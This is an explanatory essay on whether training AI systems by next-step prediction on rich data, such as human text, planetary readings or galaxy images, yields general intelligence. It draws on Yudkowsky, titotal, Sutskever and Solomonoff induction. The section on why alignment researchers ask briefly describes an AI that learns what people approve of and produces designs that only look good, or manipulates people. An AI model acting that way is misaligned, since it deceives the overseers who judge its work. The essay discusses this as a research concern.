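# Does predicting a sufficiently complex domain force general intelligence?

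## What next-step prediction is and what the dispute is about

Next-step prediction is a way of training a computer system on a sequence. The system takes in the items so far, assigns probabilities to what might come next, and is then adjusted slightly based on the actual next item. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, start their training this way on an enormous body of human writing. The items can also be things other than words, such as the nightly positions of a planet or pieces of a photograph of the sky, and people who study AI disagree about how much a system could come to understand by predicting those.

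The claim is that a system must model whatever produced a rich stream of data to predict it well, so training for ever better prediction must eventually yield a general understanding of the world. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues this for text using the transcript of a student interviewing a physics professor. It argues that a system that can predict the professor's answer to a new question, the first time that answer appears, must be able to do the physics at least as well as the professor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, made a much bolder version of the claim for physical data in his story "That Alien Message". The blogger titotal quotes a passage saying that an ideal reasoner "hooked up to a webcam" would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third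 frame of a falling apple.

The objection is that a predictor soon has little left to learn from physical data. The first frames of the falling apple are very informative, as titotal grants in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, but once the reasoner has established that the apple falls at a constant acceleration, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. For trained systems, the worry is that a recording of nature contains too few kinds of task and too little abstraction, so prediction stops improving once the system has a narrow competence in the relevant physics, and nothing then pushes it further. Human text is different, on this view, because the next sentence may depend on a sum, a legal precedent, or who is lying to whom. Someone who raises the objection can therefore accept the professor example in full. The disagreement is about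 whether prediction keeps pushing a system to improve after it reaches narrow competence, and the answer may differ between data streams.

### Words, planets and galaxies

A phone keyboard does next-step prediction when it suggests the next word. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the fragment "The Earth revolves around the ...", where a good model gives "sun" a high probability and unrelated words very low ones. If x₁, …, xₜ are the items so far, the model estimates P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), the probability of each possible next item given everything before it. For text, the items are tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

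For a planet, the items are coordinates. The system might receive the position of Mars at midnight on each of the last hundred nights and return probabilities for where Mars will be tomorrow. Newton's laws could produce this prediction, and so could a well-fitted curve with no physics in it, so researchers have run separate experiments on orbits to find out which of the two a network has learned.

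An image has no natural sequence, so engineers impose one. AstroPT, a model built to resemble a language model, cuts an image of a galaxy into patches and lines them up. In the version that the Euclid Collaboration (2025) describes in *Exploring galaxy properties with a multi-modal foundation model*, each patch is 16 by 16 pixels and the model predicts the next patch from the earlier ones. Duraphe, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *What AstroPT knows about galaxies*, trained versions of AstroPT on 8.7 million galaxy images. The "next step" here is across the picture, not forward in time, so a system trained this way can learn what galaxies look like but gets no data on how they move. What a model could learn from "the night sky" therefore depends on which recording of it is used.

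### Log loss and the entropy floor

The standard score for training a predictor is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what then happened. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. When a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance, her loss is 0.32 bits if it rains and 2.32 bits if it stays dry, because she gave dry weather only a 20% chance. If her forecasts are well calibrated, it rains on 80% of such days, and her average loss on those days is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits.

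A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads has a log loss of exactly 1 bit on every toss. One who says 90% scores 0.15 bits on heads and 3.32 bits on tails, an average of 1.74. No amount of data or intelligence gets the average below 1 bit, because the past tosses contain no information about the next. That limit is the entropy floor, the average log loss that no predictor can beat because the rest of the data is random given what can be observed. For the rainy days above, the floor is 0.72 bits if the forecaster has nothing else to go on.

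The floor depends on what information the predictor has. High-speed camera footage of the coin in mid-air, for example, would lower it. But a predictor may be unable to reach even a low floor. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) imagines a list on the internet that gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. Given the product, the primes are no longer random, apart from their order, so the floor for predicting them is close to zero. To reach it, a system would have to factor large numbers, and Yudkowsky says that GPT, the model family behind ChatGPT, will not manage this for primes of any significant size. Commenters on his post make the general point that the minimum of a loss function is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach.

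A high loss therefore doesn't mean that a stream is rich. The loss on fair coin tosses stays at 1 bit per toss forever, and a system learns nothing from them. The loss on a ticking clock soon falls to zero, and a system learns very little from that either. What a system could learn depends on the gap between a naive predictor's loss and the lowest achievable loss, and on what it takes to close that gap. A recent measure called epiplexity is meant to quantify this for observers with limited computation.

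Log loss suits words, which come from a fixed list. The Euclid Collaboration trained AstroPT on images using the Huber loss instead, which measures how far a single best guess lies from the truth. It grows with the square of the error for small errors and in proportion to the error for large ones. Because its values are not in bits, they can't be compared with a language model's log loss to tell whether images or text are harder to predict.

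### How the networks learn

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. During training, the network makes a prediction, and the training program computes the loss, works out which direction of change in each weight would have made the loss smaller, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. The program repeats these steps an enormous number of times, each time on the next batch of data. The procedure does not prescribe how the network should arrive at its predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training with evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction without making people think only about sex.

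The usual design is the transformer. At each position in the sequence, it computes how relevant every earlier item is and mixes in information from those items accordingly. The same design handles tokens, star brightness or image patches with few changes, which makes it easier to compare data streams. If two transformers of the same size end up with very different abilities, the most likely cause is a difference in their training data.

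Pretraining is the long initial phase of next-step prediction on a broad dataset. Fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows and adapts the network to a particular use. It may consist of more prediction, on examples of questions with good answers. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) argues that the network is still a predictor after this training, but of different data. Fine-tuning may also include reinforcement learning, where the updates depend on how well the system did at a task. *If Anyone Builds It* holds that the outputs then stop being pure predictions and acquire "a quality of steering". Today's chatbots have had a good deal of both kinds of fine-tuning, so their abilities are weak evidence of what prediction alone can do. Networks that have only been through pretraining provide better evidence.

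The optimistic side hopes pretraining will produce a world model, an internal representation of the state and laws behind the data that the system can use to answer new questions as well as the one it was trained on. Two newcomers to a town, described by If Anyone Builds It in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, illustrate the difference this makes. Alice memorises her routes to the hardware store and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be quicker on her usual trips, but only Beth can find her way on a new one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that prediction over sufficiently diverse data may produce something like Beth's map without anyone asking for it, in the form of a mixture of predictive models that covers actions and dynamics. The objectors think physical data are not diverse enough for this. Another concern is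 that each training step scores one prediction, as *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) points out, so the score doesn't measure what happens when a system has to run for many steps on its own outputs.

To test what AstroPT had learned, Duraphe and colleagues froze the network at various stages of training and checked whether a simple linear formula could read off a galaxy's properties from the network's internal activity. Apparent brightness became readable early. Redshift, the stretching of light from which astronomers infer distance, came later and more weakly, and the rate of star formation relative to a galaxy's mass barely emerged within one pass through the data. The network had no labels for any of these properties during training, so it learned some astrophysics from patch prediction alone, which supports the claim's first step. But the team cautions that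 a property can be readable without the network using it. They also found that the network's internal directions for redshift and mass line up, and they attribute this mostly to the survey, which catalogues a distant galaxy only if it is unusually bright and massive. The network's representation therefore partly reflects how the survey selects galaxies.

Transfer means better or faster learning on a new task because of training on a different one. *The Scaling Law in Stellar Light Curves* (2024) gives a clear example. Its networks learned to predict a star's next brightness reading, and then to estimate the star's surface gravity. With 10,000 labelled stars, the larger networks did better than a transformer trained from scratch on 100,000. Both of these tasks are about stars, whereas the dispute is about transfer from starlight to less closely related subjects, such as algebra.

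Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as networks and datasets grow. The common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of data, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. E is the floor. The remaining terms shrink as N and D increase. With made-up numbers: if the floor is 1 bit, data are plentiful and the exponent α is 0.3, then each tenfold increase in size halves the remaining gap, and the loss goes from 1.4 to 1.2 to 1.1. Saturation is the stretch where further increases bring almost nothing. One should not read too much into a fitted E. It stands for whatever this kind of network failed to predict at any size in the experiment, and that can include structure which a better learner would have found.

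The light-curve study shows why the floor term matters. Its fitted formula has no such term, and under it ten times the computation lowers the prediction loss by only about 1%. The curve could be this flat because the networks were close to a floor set by measurement noise, or because they had plenty left to learn and were learning it slowly. Without a floor term, the formula can't distinguish these explanations. The error in estimating surface gravity still fell by about 13% for each tenfold increase in model size, so a representation can keep getting more useful even when the loss curve is nearly flat.

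### What would count as general intelligence

For this dispute, general intelligence means the ability to learn and perform well across many different tasks, including tasks absent from training. There is no agreed way to measure it. *If Anyone Builds It* describes it similarly, as predicting and steering in a wider range of environments, but concedes that it cannot quantify "environments" well enough to give a formal definition. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), leading definitions disagree about what they are measuring, so the same system can pass one and fail another.

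The most concrete proposals for defining general intelligence use humans as the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as its benchmark, adapts human psychological tests across ten cognitive domains, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a measure built around human abilities is not general. This objection has some force for a system trained on galaxy images, which would fail the human tests because it cannot read the questions, whatever its other abilities. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests looking at how much a system learns rather than how much it knows, which is easier to apply here. One can give the galaxy network some examples of a new, unrelated task and compare its performance with that of an untrained network given the same examples.

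### Why alignment researchers ask

Some of the interest in training on physical data is purely scientific. Shirley Ho, who leads the research initiative Polymathic AI, told the Simons Foundation for *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (2026) that chatbots are "not grounded in physical reality". Her team builds large models for science instead. That project can succeed without producing general intelligence.

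Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, have a different reason. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue for putting more work into systems that do not model human beings. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit network and human inspectors approve the design. Their approval is much better evidence that the design is good if the AI knows nothing about people, because an AI that has learned what people approve of may produce a design that only looks good. A system that models human psychology accurately is also closer to one that manipulates people. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that training in a virtual environment would be much less likely to produce models of humans than training on human text and video.

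*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a scheme of this kind called STEM AI, which trains a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics and uses tools that inspect its internals to check that it is not modeling anything else. People compose these problems, and Kumar and Garrabrant observe that even abstract puzzles carry some information about their designers. Recordings of nature, such as planetary positions or raw images of the sky, carry far less. That makes them attractive training data for this purpose, provided that a system trained on them would be capable enough to be useful. Hubinger does not assume this even for STEM problems. He leaves open how well machine learning would do on them compared with language, and he thinks the restriction could severely limit the system's uses, though protein folding alone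 might justify the approach. He adds that even a more capable system of this kind could not help align other systems with humans, because it would not model humans.

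## Setting out the argument step by step

Whether a recording of nature could train a generally capable system depends on an argument that its supporters usually give in a sentence or two. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Causes: past a certain point, a predictor can lower its log loss only by representing what caused the data.
2. Connection: in a rich domain the causes are many, and they bear on one another.
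3. Economy: general reasoning is the cheapest way to represent many connected causes, because a separate rule for every case would take up far more of the network.
4. Search: training finds the cheapest way.

If all four steps hold, enough training on a rich stream should produce general intelligence. The list is a reconstruction, because people who make the argument tend to run the steps together. They often appear to disagree about the whole argument when they disagree about only one step.

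### Predicting well and understanding

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave a well-known defence of Causes in March 2023. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He based this on compression, since good predictions make it possible to store a text in fewer bits. He argued that compressing the statistics of a text requires understanding what in the world produces them, which for human writing includes the writer's thoughts and feelings.

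Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a medical example in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A hospital patient develops confusion and tremors, and the next word of the medical report describes the level of ammonia in the blood. The doctor only had to write down a measurement, but the model has to predict it. It gives "elevated" a 70% chance and "normal" 20%, and the actual word is "normal", so its loss is 2.32 bits. If it had understood the case well enough to give "normal" 60%, the loss would have been 0.74 bits, so training strengthens whatever in the network favoured the right answer.

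OpenAI had some early experimental support for this. In a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Sutskever described a small network that OpenAI trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He said that one of its units came to track the sentiment of the review. A reviewer's opinion is a cause of the reviewer's words, and the network came to represent it through training on prediction alone. But an opinion of this kind is a very simple cause, and representing it doesn't require anything like general intelligence.

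Representing a cause improves a system's predictions only if that cause affects the next item. The medical model's predictions improve if it represents how a failing liver affects the blood, but not if it represents who built the hospital.

Even when a cause makes a difference, the reward can be tiny. Sutskever asked Huang to imagine a model predicting the culprit's name on the last page of a detective novel, just as the detective is about to reveal it. If there are eight suspects, a model that gives each an equal chance loses 3 bits, while a model that has identified the culprit loses almost nothing. In a novel of 100,000 words, solving the mystery reduces the average loss by about 0.00003 bits per word. A model could get some of that improvement without following the clues, by learning that the culprit is rarely the obvious suspect. For Search to hold here, training has to keep picking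 up very small gains after it has exhausted the large ones, and the same kind of reasoning has to improve predictions in many other passages.

Some evidence also goes against Economy and Search taken together. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the researcher Keyon Vafa described AI that can look competent at giving directions in Manhattan while relying on countless memorised rules rather than a coherent map. Such a system resembles Alice, the newcomer who memorised her routes, but with far more routes. A single map would presumably be more compact than all those rules. So either a map is not the most economical solution for a network of that design, or it is and training failed to find it. Either possibility weakens the argument, at least for that network and that amount of training.

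### Three conclusions of different strength

The weakest conclusion is that general intelligence would help with prediction. It requires only a mild form of Causes, on which representing causes is one good way to lower the loss, and enough Connection for narrow rules to miss something. This conclusion holds for a great many data streams. For example, someone who understands weather, industry and human habits will predict a city's electricity use better than someone who has memorised last year's figures. But a system won't necessarily acquire an ability just because it would be useful.

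A stronger conclusion is that any system that predicts perfectly, and so reaches the entropy floor, must have general intelligence. This requires Causes to hold strictly, with no other way to reach the floor. Connection must hold for the particular stream being predicted, because if narrow physics is enough to reach the floor, perfect prediction of that stream doesn't require general intelligence. Economy must be supplemented with a limit on the predictor's size, so that only economical methods fit. Without that limit, an enormous table listing every possible history with the right probabilities would predict perfectly without reasoning about anything. The conclusion doesn't depend on Search, because it is about what a perfect predictor would be like, whether or not anybody can train one.

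Anyone choosing training data needs the conclusion that real training produces general intelligence. That takes all four premises, and it also takes a loss that keeps falling until general reasoning becomes worthwhile. One can't get there from the claim about perfect prediction alone, because real networks stop short of the floor and may stop at narrow competence. (Strictly, one could also get there without it. Training might produce a general reasoner on a stream that a narrower system could have predicted just as well.)

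Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes move quickly between these claims. In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* they write, "Success often requires such skills, so gradient descent will find them." They are assuming Search when they infer that gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network by adjusting its weights, will find the skills. They are more cautious about actual systems. They end the same answer by claiming only that an AI trained to predict human data could surpass us "in principle", and elsewhere on the site they say they do not know whether language models will learn the patterns needed to automate science.

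Sutskever's claim was also conditional on predicting the next token "well enough". In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The two remarks are compatible, because a perfect predictor of human text might understand everything behind it, while the predictors we know how to train understand much less.

### Tycho Brahe's readings of Mars

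In the same answer, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a model that has trained only on texts from 1601 or earlier and has never heard of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe. The model must predict each entry in Brahe's journal, where he noted the position of Mars every evening. Seen from Earth, Mars usually drifts one way against the stars, but occasionally it reverses direction for a while. A model that continues last week's drift will do well on most nights and badly near the reversals, so training would strengthen whatever parts of the network help predict when the reversals happen.

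Brahe never worked out the laws behind his data. Johannes Kepler later used the data to discover that planets move in ellipses, which inspired Newton's theory of gravitation. But Brahe recorded where Mars was whether or not he could have predicted it. A model can therefore keep improving at predicting Brahe's journal even after it predicts the motion of Mars better than Brahe could.

If the model's uncertainty about the next position follows a bell curve, halving the curve's width lowers the prediction loss by 1 bit per reading. The loss can't fall below the entropy floor, which here is set by the random error in Brahe's measurements. Until the model reaches that floor, training rewards better predictions. The example makes a good case for what Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show, that a system trained to predict people can come to know things those people don't.

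The example is much weaker evidence about what training on planetary data alone would produce. This model is trained on the texts of its time before it sees any of Brahe's entries, so it already has language, arithmetic, geometry and earlier astronomers' accounts of the planets. Any general reasoning ability it has probably came from those texts, and the Mars readings give it something new to apply that ability to. A network with random initial weights, trained only on planetary positions, would have none of this background.

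The network might not learn any physics from the journal, since a well-fitted curve with no physics in it could also predict when the turns happen. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training "and training and training" the model. A large network trained that much on a finite journal could also memorise the entries, so the test would have to use readings it has never seen.

The two authors concede part of this. In a footnote to their answer, they say that language models trained on orbital trajectories fail to apply Newtonian mechanics, and they use this to support their remark that modern systems are "not quite there yet". This failure counts against the claim that training produces understanding, in the one domain where it should according to the thought experiment, but it doesn't count against the claim that understanding would help.

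### The flickering stars and the falling apple

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) seems not to need the library. In a world where the average IQ is 140, certain stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star each second. The signal lasts a month and a half and delivers 4,194,304 bits. Analysts notice that it began roughly repeating itself after 16,384 bits and infer that the bits form a grid. After ten years of work, they have narrowed their theories to two. The grid is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a pattern that evolves by simple local rules.

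The second grid fits small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space. The third contains information about how those movements change, and the physicists have to make major revisions to their physics. The fourth adds little, and the next three look much as they expected. The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens sending the signal stand for us.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He accepts a limit, since one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But twenty bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones, and a frame of video contains far more than that. He compares Einstein with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. His remark about the webcam and the falling apple is meant to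 show how much an ideal reasoner could learn from very little evidence.

The story is awkward as evidence about physical data because its flickering stars carry a message from minds. Much later, the grids show beings with tentacles trying to teach humanity the word "rock". Humanity then learns about the aliens' psychology, talks them into giving it internet access, and reads their physics papers. By the fourth grid, new grids had stopped adding much to the physics, and most of what humanity learns afterwards comes from the senders. A real recording of the night sky has no sender, so it resembles the part of the story where new grids add less and less.

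The analysts also know a great deal before the first star flickers. An early commenter on *That Alien Message* pointed out that people can decode such a signal only because a lifetime of rich experience has formed their minds. The commenter wrote that an uploaded Einstein shown one frame every decade would go mad. Yudkowsky's own remark that Riemann invented his geometries before Einstein had a use for them supports the same point. Einstein could use mathematics that other people had produced while working on other problems.

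titotal, a computational physicist, goes after the apple itself. Three frames are the fewest that can reveal an acceleration. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the apple's heights in three evenly spaced frames and the acceleration is constant, its height in the fourth is

x₄ = 3x₃ − 3x₂ + x₁

A predictor that uses this formula needs no theory of gravity, and many theories are consistent with it. The camera could be inside an accelerating spaceship. The ground could exert a constant force on everything, or objects could have some unseen property like electric charge that draws them down. titotal also asks why, even if masses do attract each other, the force should fall with the square of the distance and not with the cube. On Earth, an inverse-square pull grows by less than one part in a million over a two-metre fall, which is too little for a webcam to detect.

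Two apples falling side by side in the video would, if anything, count against Newton's theory of gravity, because they fall in parallel and show no sign of attracting each other. The attraction between them is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force billions of times larger. To explain the fall by mass, a reasoner would have to suppose that an object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple is out of view. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but this kind of experiment "cannot be conducted by accident", as titotal puts it. Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance, and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

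Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote that general relativity would be under consideration, though perhaps not as the dominant hypothesis. titotal takes him to mean that the reasoner would rate it as fairly likely, and objects that a monkey with a typewriter could produce the equations without deducing anything. Yudkowsky may well be right on his weaker reading. But that reading doesn't help a trained predictor much, because log loss can't favour one theory over another when both predict the same frames. Causes fails here because, beyond constant acceleration, the true cause of the fall makes no visible difference to the video.

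That is true of webcam footage of apples, but it may not be true of every physical data stream. titotal makes an exception for astronomical data that happened to appear in the background of the shot. The classic evidence for general relativity included a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun, and a sufficiently precise recording of the sky could contain both.

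### Why inferences have to build on one another

Another reply is that even if the frames did contain enough information, a learner might not be able to draw every conclusion it supports. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has done research at Amazon and Google Brain, distinguishes the "maximum inference", everything that follows from the data in principle, from what a learner can work out. For example, a map and a list of cities determine the shortest route through all of them, but with a couple of hundred cities, there are far too many routes to check them all.

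The author argues that discovering gravity must also take many steps, each resting on earlier ones, just as a learner has to learn to multiply before learning to raise numbers to powers. A learner can skip a step only by reusing knowledge from somewhere else. That knowledge could be built in as an inductive bias, a preference for certain kinds of pattern, but somebody or something had to supply it. On this view, a superintelligence that knows nothing is impossible, because intelligence largely consists of the abstractions a system has already stored.

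A commenter replies that the limits on learning may be real and still lie far above human performance, just as multiplication has limits but a cheap 1980s home computer can still outperform all of humanity at it. That seems right, and the author doesn't claim to know where the limits lie. The sequential picture still matters for Search, because if a network can only take steps that are within reach of what it already represents, the data have to offer a series of such steps, each lowering the loss a little. Planetary positions offer one, from steady drift to repeating loops to elliptical orbits to gravity, but they don't obviously offer a next step from gravity to, say, medicine or law.

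### Text, Go and the middle position

Some people accept the argument for human text but not for training in general. They think a sufficiently good predictor of everything people have written would be generally intelligent, because the texts describe so many parts of the world. They think intensive training on most other demanding tasks would not produce general intelligence, and their usual example is the board game Go.

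Go is a useful comparison because training worked so well there. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game entirely by playing against itself and, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, passed the top human players after three days. Training can therefore find strategies that people never taught the system, so Search looks strong, at least for this game. But AlphaGo Zero learned only Go. The game has few rules and everything that matters is on the board, so Connection gives us no reason to expect the system to learn about anything else.

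People disagree about how narrow such systems are. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* claims that these reinforcement-learning systems did not generalise, and that mastering one task wouldn't necessarily make the next one faster to learn. A commenter replies that AlphaZero, a successor that could teach itself to play Go, chess or shogi at a superhuman level when given the rules, seemed "neither slow nor ungeneral". But AlphaZero's generality is in its training method, which works for several board games. Training a network on chess doesn't make that network good at Go, and the question in the night sky case is about the trained network.

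Go is an imperfect guide to prediction, since AlphaGo Zero trained to win games, not to forecast a recording. But Go does show that a task can reward ever greater skill without rewarding a wider range of skills. Predicting a physical system might be similar, and we have to examine the system to find out.

### Prediction, steering and the passive observer

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* into prediction, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is choosing actions that bring about some outcome. One can score predictions objectively, so two minds with the same information will tend to agree more as they get better at predicting. Two excellent steerers may not agree about anything, because skill doesn't determine what they are aiming for. For example, generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally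 good.

A webcam pointed out of a window at the sky illustrates how good predictors agree. Almost any model that gets good at predicting the next frame will expect blue, grey or black rather than plaid, largely regardless of how the model works. This raises a problem for the argument from prediction to general intelligence. If very different mechanisms can make the same predictions, then good predictions are poor evidence of any particular mechanism, including general reasoning.

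Their example of narrow prediction is the stock market, which forecasts short-term share prices better than any individual can. It is an imperfect counterexample to the idea that good prediction requires general intelligence, because the market is accurate only because generally intelligent people earn money by correcting its mistakes. It does show that the intelligence behind a forecast need not be available for other tasks, since the market can't be used to design a bridge.

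Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that predicting at a superhuman level requires steering. To predict part of the physical world, one sometimes has to develop a theory, design an experiment to test it, and change the plan when the apparatus turns out to need stronger magnets. They count all of this as steering, along with deciding which thoughts to have and in what order. They conclude in *If Anyone Builds It* that training for pure prediction would probably eventually produce steering, even if nobody trained the system to carry out tasks.

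This works better for some predictors than for others. A scientist who wants to know whether apples attract each other can build Cavendish's apparatus. A network in pretraining receives a fixed recording, and it can't move the camera, collect more observations or change the next frame through its output. The ability to design experiments would not lower its loss unless the data included experimenters whose choices it had to predict. Human text does include them, along with reports of what they found, so a text predictor can learn from Cavendish's experiment without running it.

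A passive predictor can steer only its own computation, for example by directing it to the parts of the input that matter most. A transformer already does something like this when it computes how relevant each earlier item is. If a network could also plan a long calculation, check it and start again, that would count as a step towards general reasoning. But this ability lowers the loss only where predicting the data requires such a calculation, so the argument again depends on Connection and on what the stream contains. A recording of the sky, for example, contains only natural experiments, such as a planet passing close to its star or starlight grazing the Sun during an eclipse.

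## Working out what a perfect predictor would need

Testing whether a perfect predictor must have general intelligence doesn't require training a model, because mathematicians have worked out how an ideal predictor would behave. Most of their results assume unlimited computation, so they are little guide to what a real network will learn. But they do show that, as a rule, a predictor can reach the entropy floor on a single data stream without general intelligence.

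### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a string of a trillion zeros. A very short program can print it with a loop, so its complexity is low. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no such program, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

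Ray Solomonoff had the idea first. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov reached it independently, and it became known by Kolmogorov's name.

The complexity of the source matters for prediction, not the complexity of its output. The source's program computes the probability of each next item. A fair coin is a very simple source because its program just returns one half every time, even though the tosses can't be compressed.

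The Solar System is also a fairly simple source. Its program needs Newton's laws, a method for calculating orbits, and the mass, position and velocity of each body. That is seven numbers each for the Sun and eight planets. At 50 bits per number, the 63 numbers take up 3,150 bits, about as much as 400 characters of plain text.

### A weighted vote of programs

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed basing predictions on the lengths of the programs that could have produced the data. Imagine writing a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Any particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^−ℓ. The probability that the output begins with the data x is then

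M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x (leaving out any that merely add unused bits to a shorter one). To predict the next bit, one compares M for the data followed by a 0 with M for the data followed by a 1. This is a weighted vote. Every program that has reproduced the data so far votes for whatever it would print next, and each extra bit of length halves its weight. A program that gets an item wrong loses its vote for good.

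Legg and Hutter use the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 to show why the weights matter. The obvious next number is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. If the program for the even numbers took 20 bits and the program for this formula took 60, 10 would get 2^40 times as much weight as 58, or about a trillion times as much.

The sources can also be random. Hutter (2007) explains in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that a vote of programs that each print one fixed sequence gives the same result, up to a constant factor, as a vote of programs that compute probabilities. Solomonoff induction therefore covers the weather as well as the digits of π. Nobody can run it, because no general method can determine whether a program will ever print its next item.

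### How much a simple source can teach

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the total error of this method is finite for any source that a program can describe. Hutter (1999), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, states the result for sequences of 0s and 1s:

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

Here μ is the true source. The error at each step is the difference between the probability the learner gives to the next bit being 1 and the true probability. One squares these differences, adds them up over the whole endless stream, and averages over the streams the source could have produced. (There is also a small additive constant that depends on the programming language.)

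The bound holds because the true source is one of the candidates in the vote, with a weight of about 2^−K. The learner therefore always assigns the data at least about 2^−K times the probability that the true source assigns them. In terms of negative logarithms, the learner's total log loss exceeds the true source's by at most about K bits, however long the stream runs. The squared error at each step is at most half the expected extra log loss at that step, measured in natural logarithms. The factor ln 2 comes from converting bits to natural logarithms.

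Suppose 1,000 bits are enough to describe the source. The learner's total squared error over an endless stream is then at most 0.3466 × 1,000, or about 347. If the next bit is certain and the learner gives it 50%, the squared error is 0.25, so the learner can make at most about 1,390 predictions that bad. Its total log loss is at most about 1,000 bits higher than that of someone who knew the source from the start. Over a billion items, that averages to a millionth of a bit per item. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a squared-error bound twice as large, but only because it counts the error on the 0 and the error on the 1 separately.

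This quantifies titotal's complaint about the falling apple, that an ideal learner can learn only so much from a domain governed by simple rules. Hutter warns in his 2007 paper that a limit on the total doesn't guarantee anything about the next item. A source could behave regularly for a million steps and then do something new, as when a comet with a very long orbit returns. So some of the learning can come late, though the total stays the same.

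Usually much of the error comes early. Hutter imagines a stream that forever repeats one picture that takes a million bits to describe. The bound on the total error would allow almost a million errors, but anyone who has seen the picture a couple of times expects it again. Hutter gives a second bound that reflects this, in which the error still to come depends on how many bits it takes to describe the source given the data already seen. With planets, a few sufficiently precise observations fix most of the 3,150 bits, and the remaining nights add very little error.

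### Where the ideal learner's generality comes from

Solomonoff's learner is as general as a predictor could be, but it is general from the start because it gives every program some probability before the first item arrives. The data only eliminate programs. The learner therefore doesn't show that predicting a complex domain makes a system general. A network with random initial weights doesn't start with a comparable range of programs.

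Training can produce something comparable to Solomonoff's predictor if the data are right. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) describes a setting in which each training sequence comes from an environment drawn at random from a large collection. A flexible enough network that minimises log loss there learns to predict with a weighted mixture of those environments. It infers from the first few items which environment it is probably in and predicts accordingly, which is a form of in-context learning. This yields Solomonoff's predictor only if the collection contains every environment that a program can describe, with simpler ones appearing more often. A recording of planetary positions contains one environment, or at most a small family of similar ones, so the best predictor for it is a mixture of just those.

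Li and Teng's own contribution concerns predictors that are close to this ideal but don't reach it. Suppose a predictor's total log loss exceeds the ideal by η bits. Averaged over the training environments, the extra squared error is at most 0.69η. In a single environment that makes up a fraction w of the training mixture, however, it can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor. With η at a thousandth of a bit and an environment that turns up once in a million sequences, that is on the order of 1,000 units. An almost perfect average is therefore compatible with very poor performance on rare tasks. (The work is a preprint, and Li and Teng say that they drafted the proofs with AI tools and then checked them.)

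This matters for text as well. If advanced mathematics makes up a tiny part of a training set, a very good overall loss doesn't show that the network can do it.

### One sequence or every sequence

Solomonoff's method is simple to describe but impossible to run. Legg (2006) asked in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* whether a program that can actually run might be both simple and very general. By his lenient standard, a predictor "learns" a sequence of 0s and 1s if it gets every item right from some point on, no matter how much data and computation it uses.

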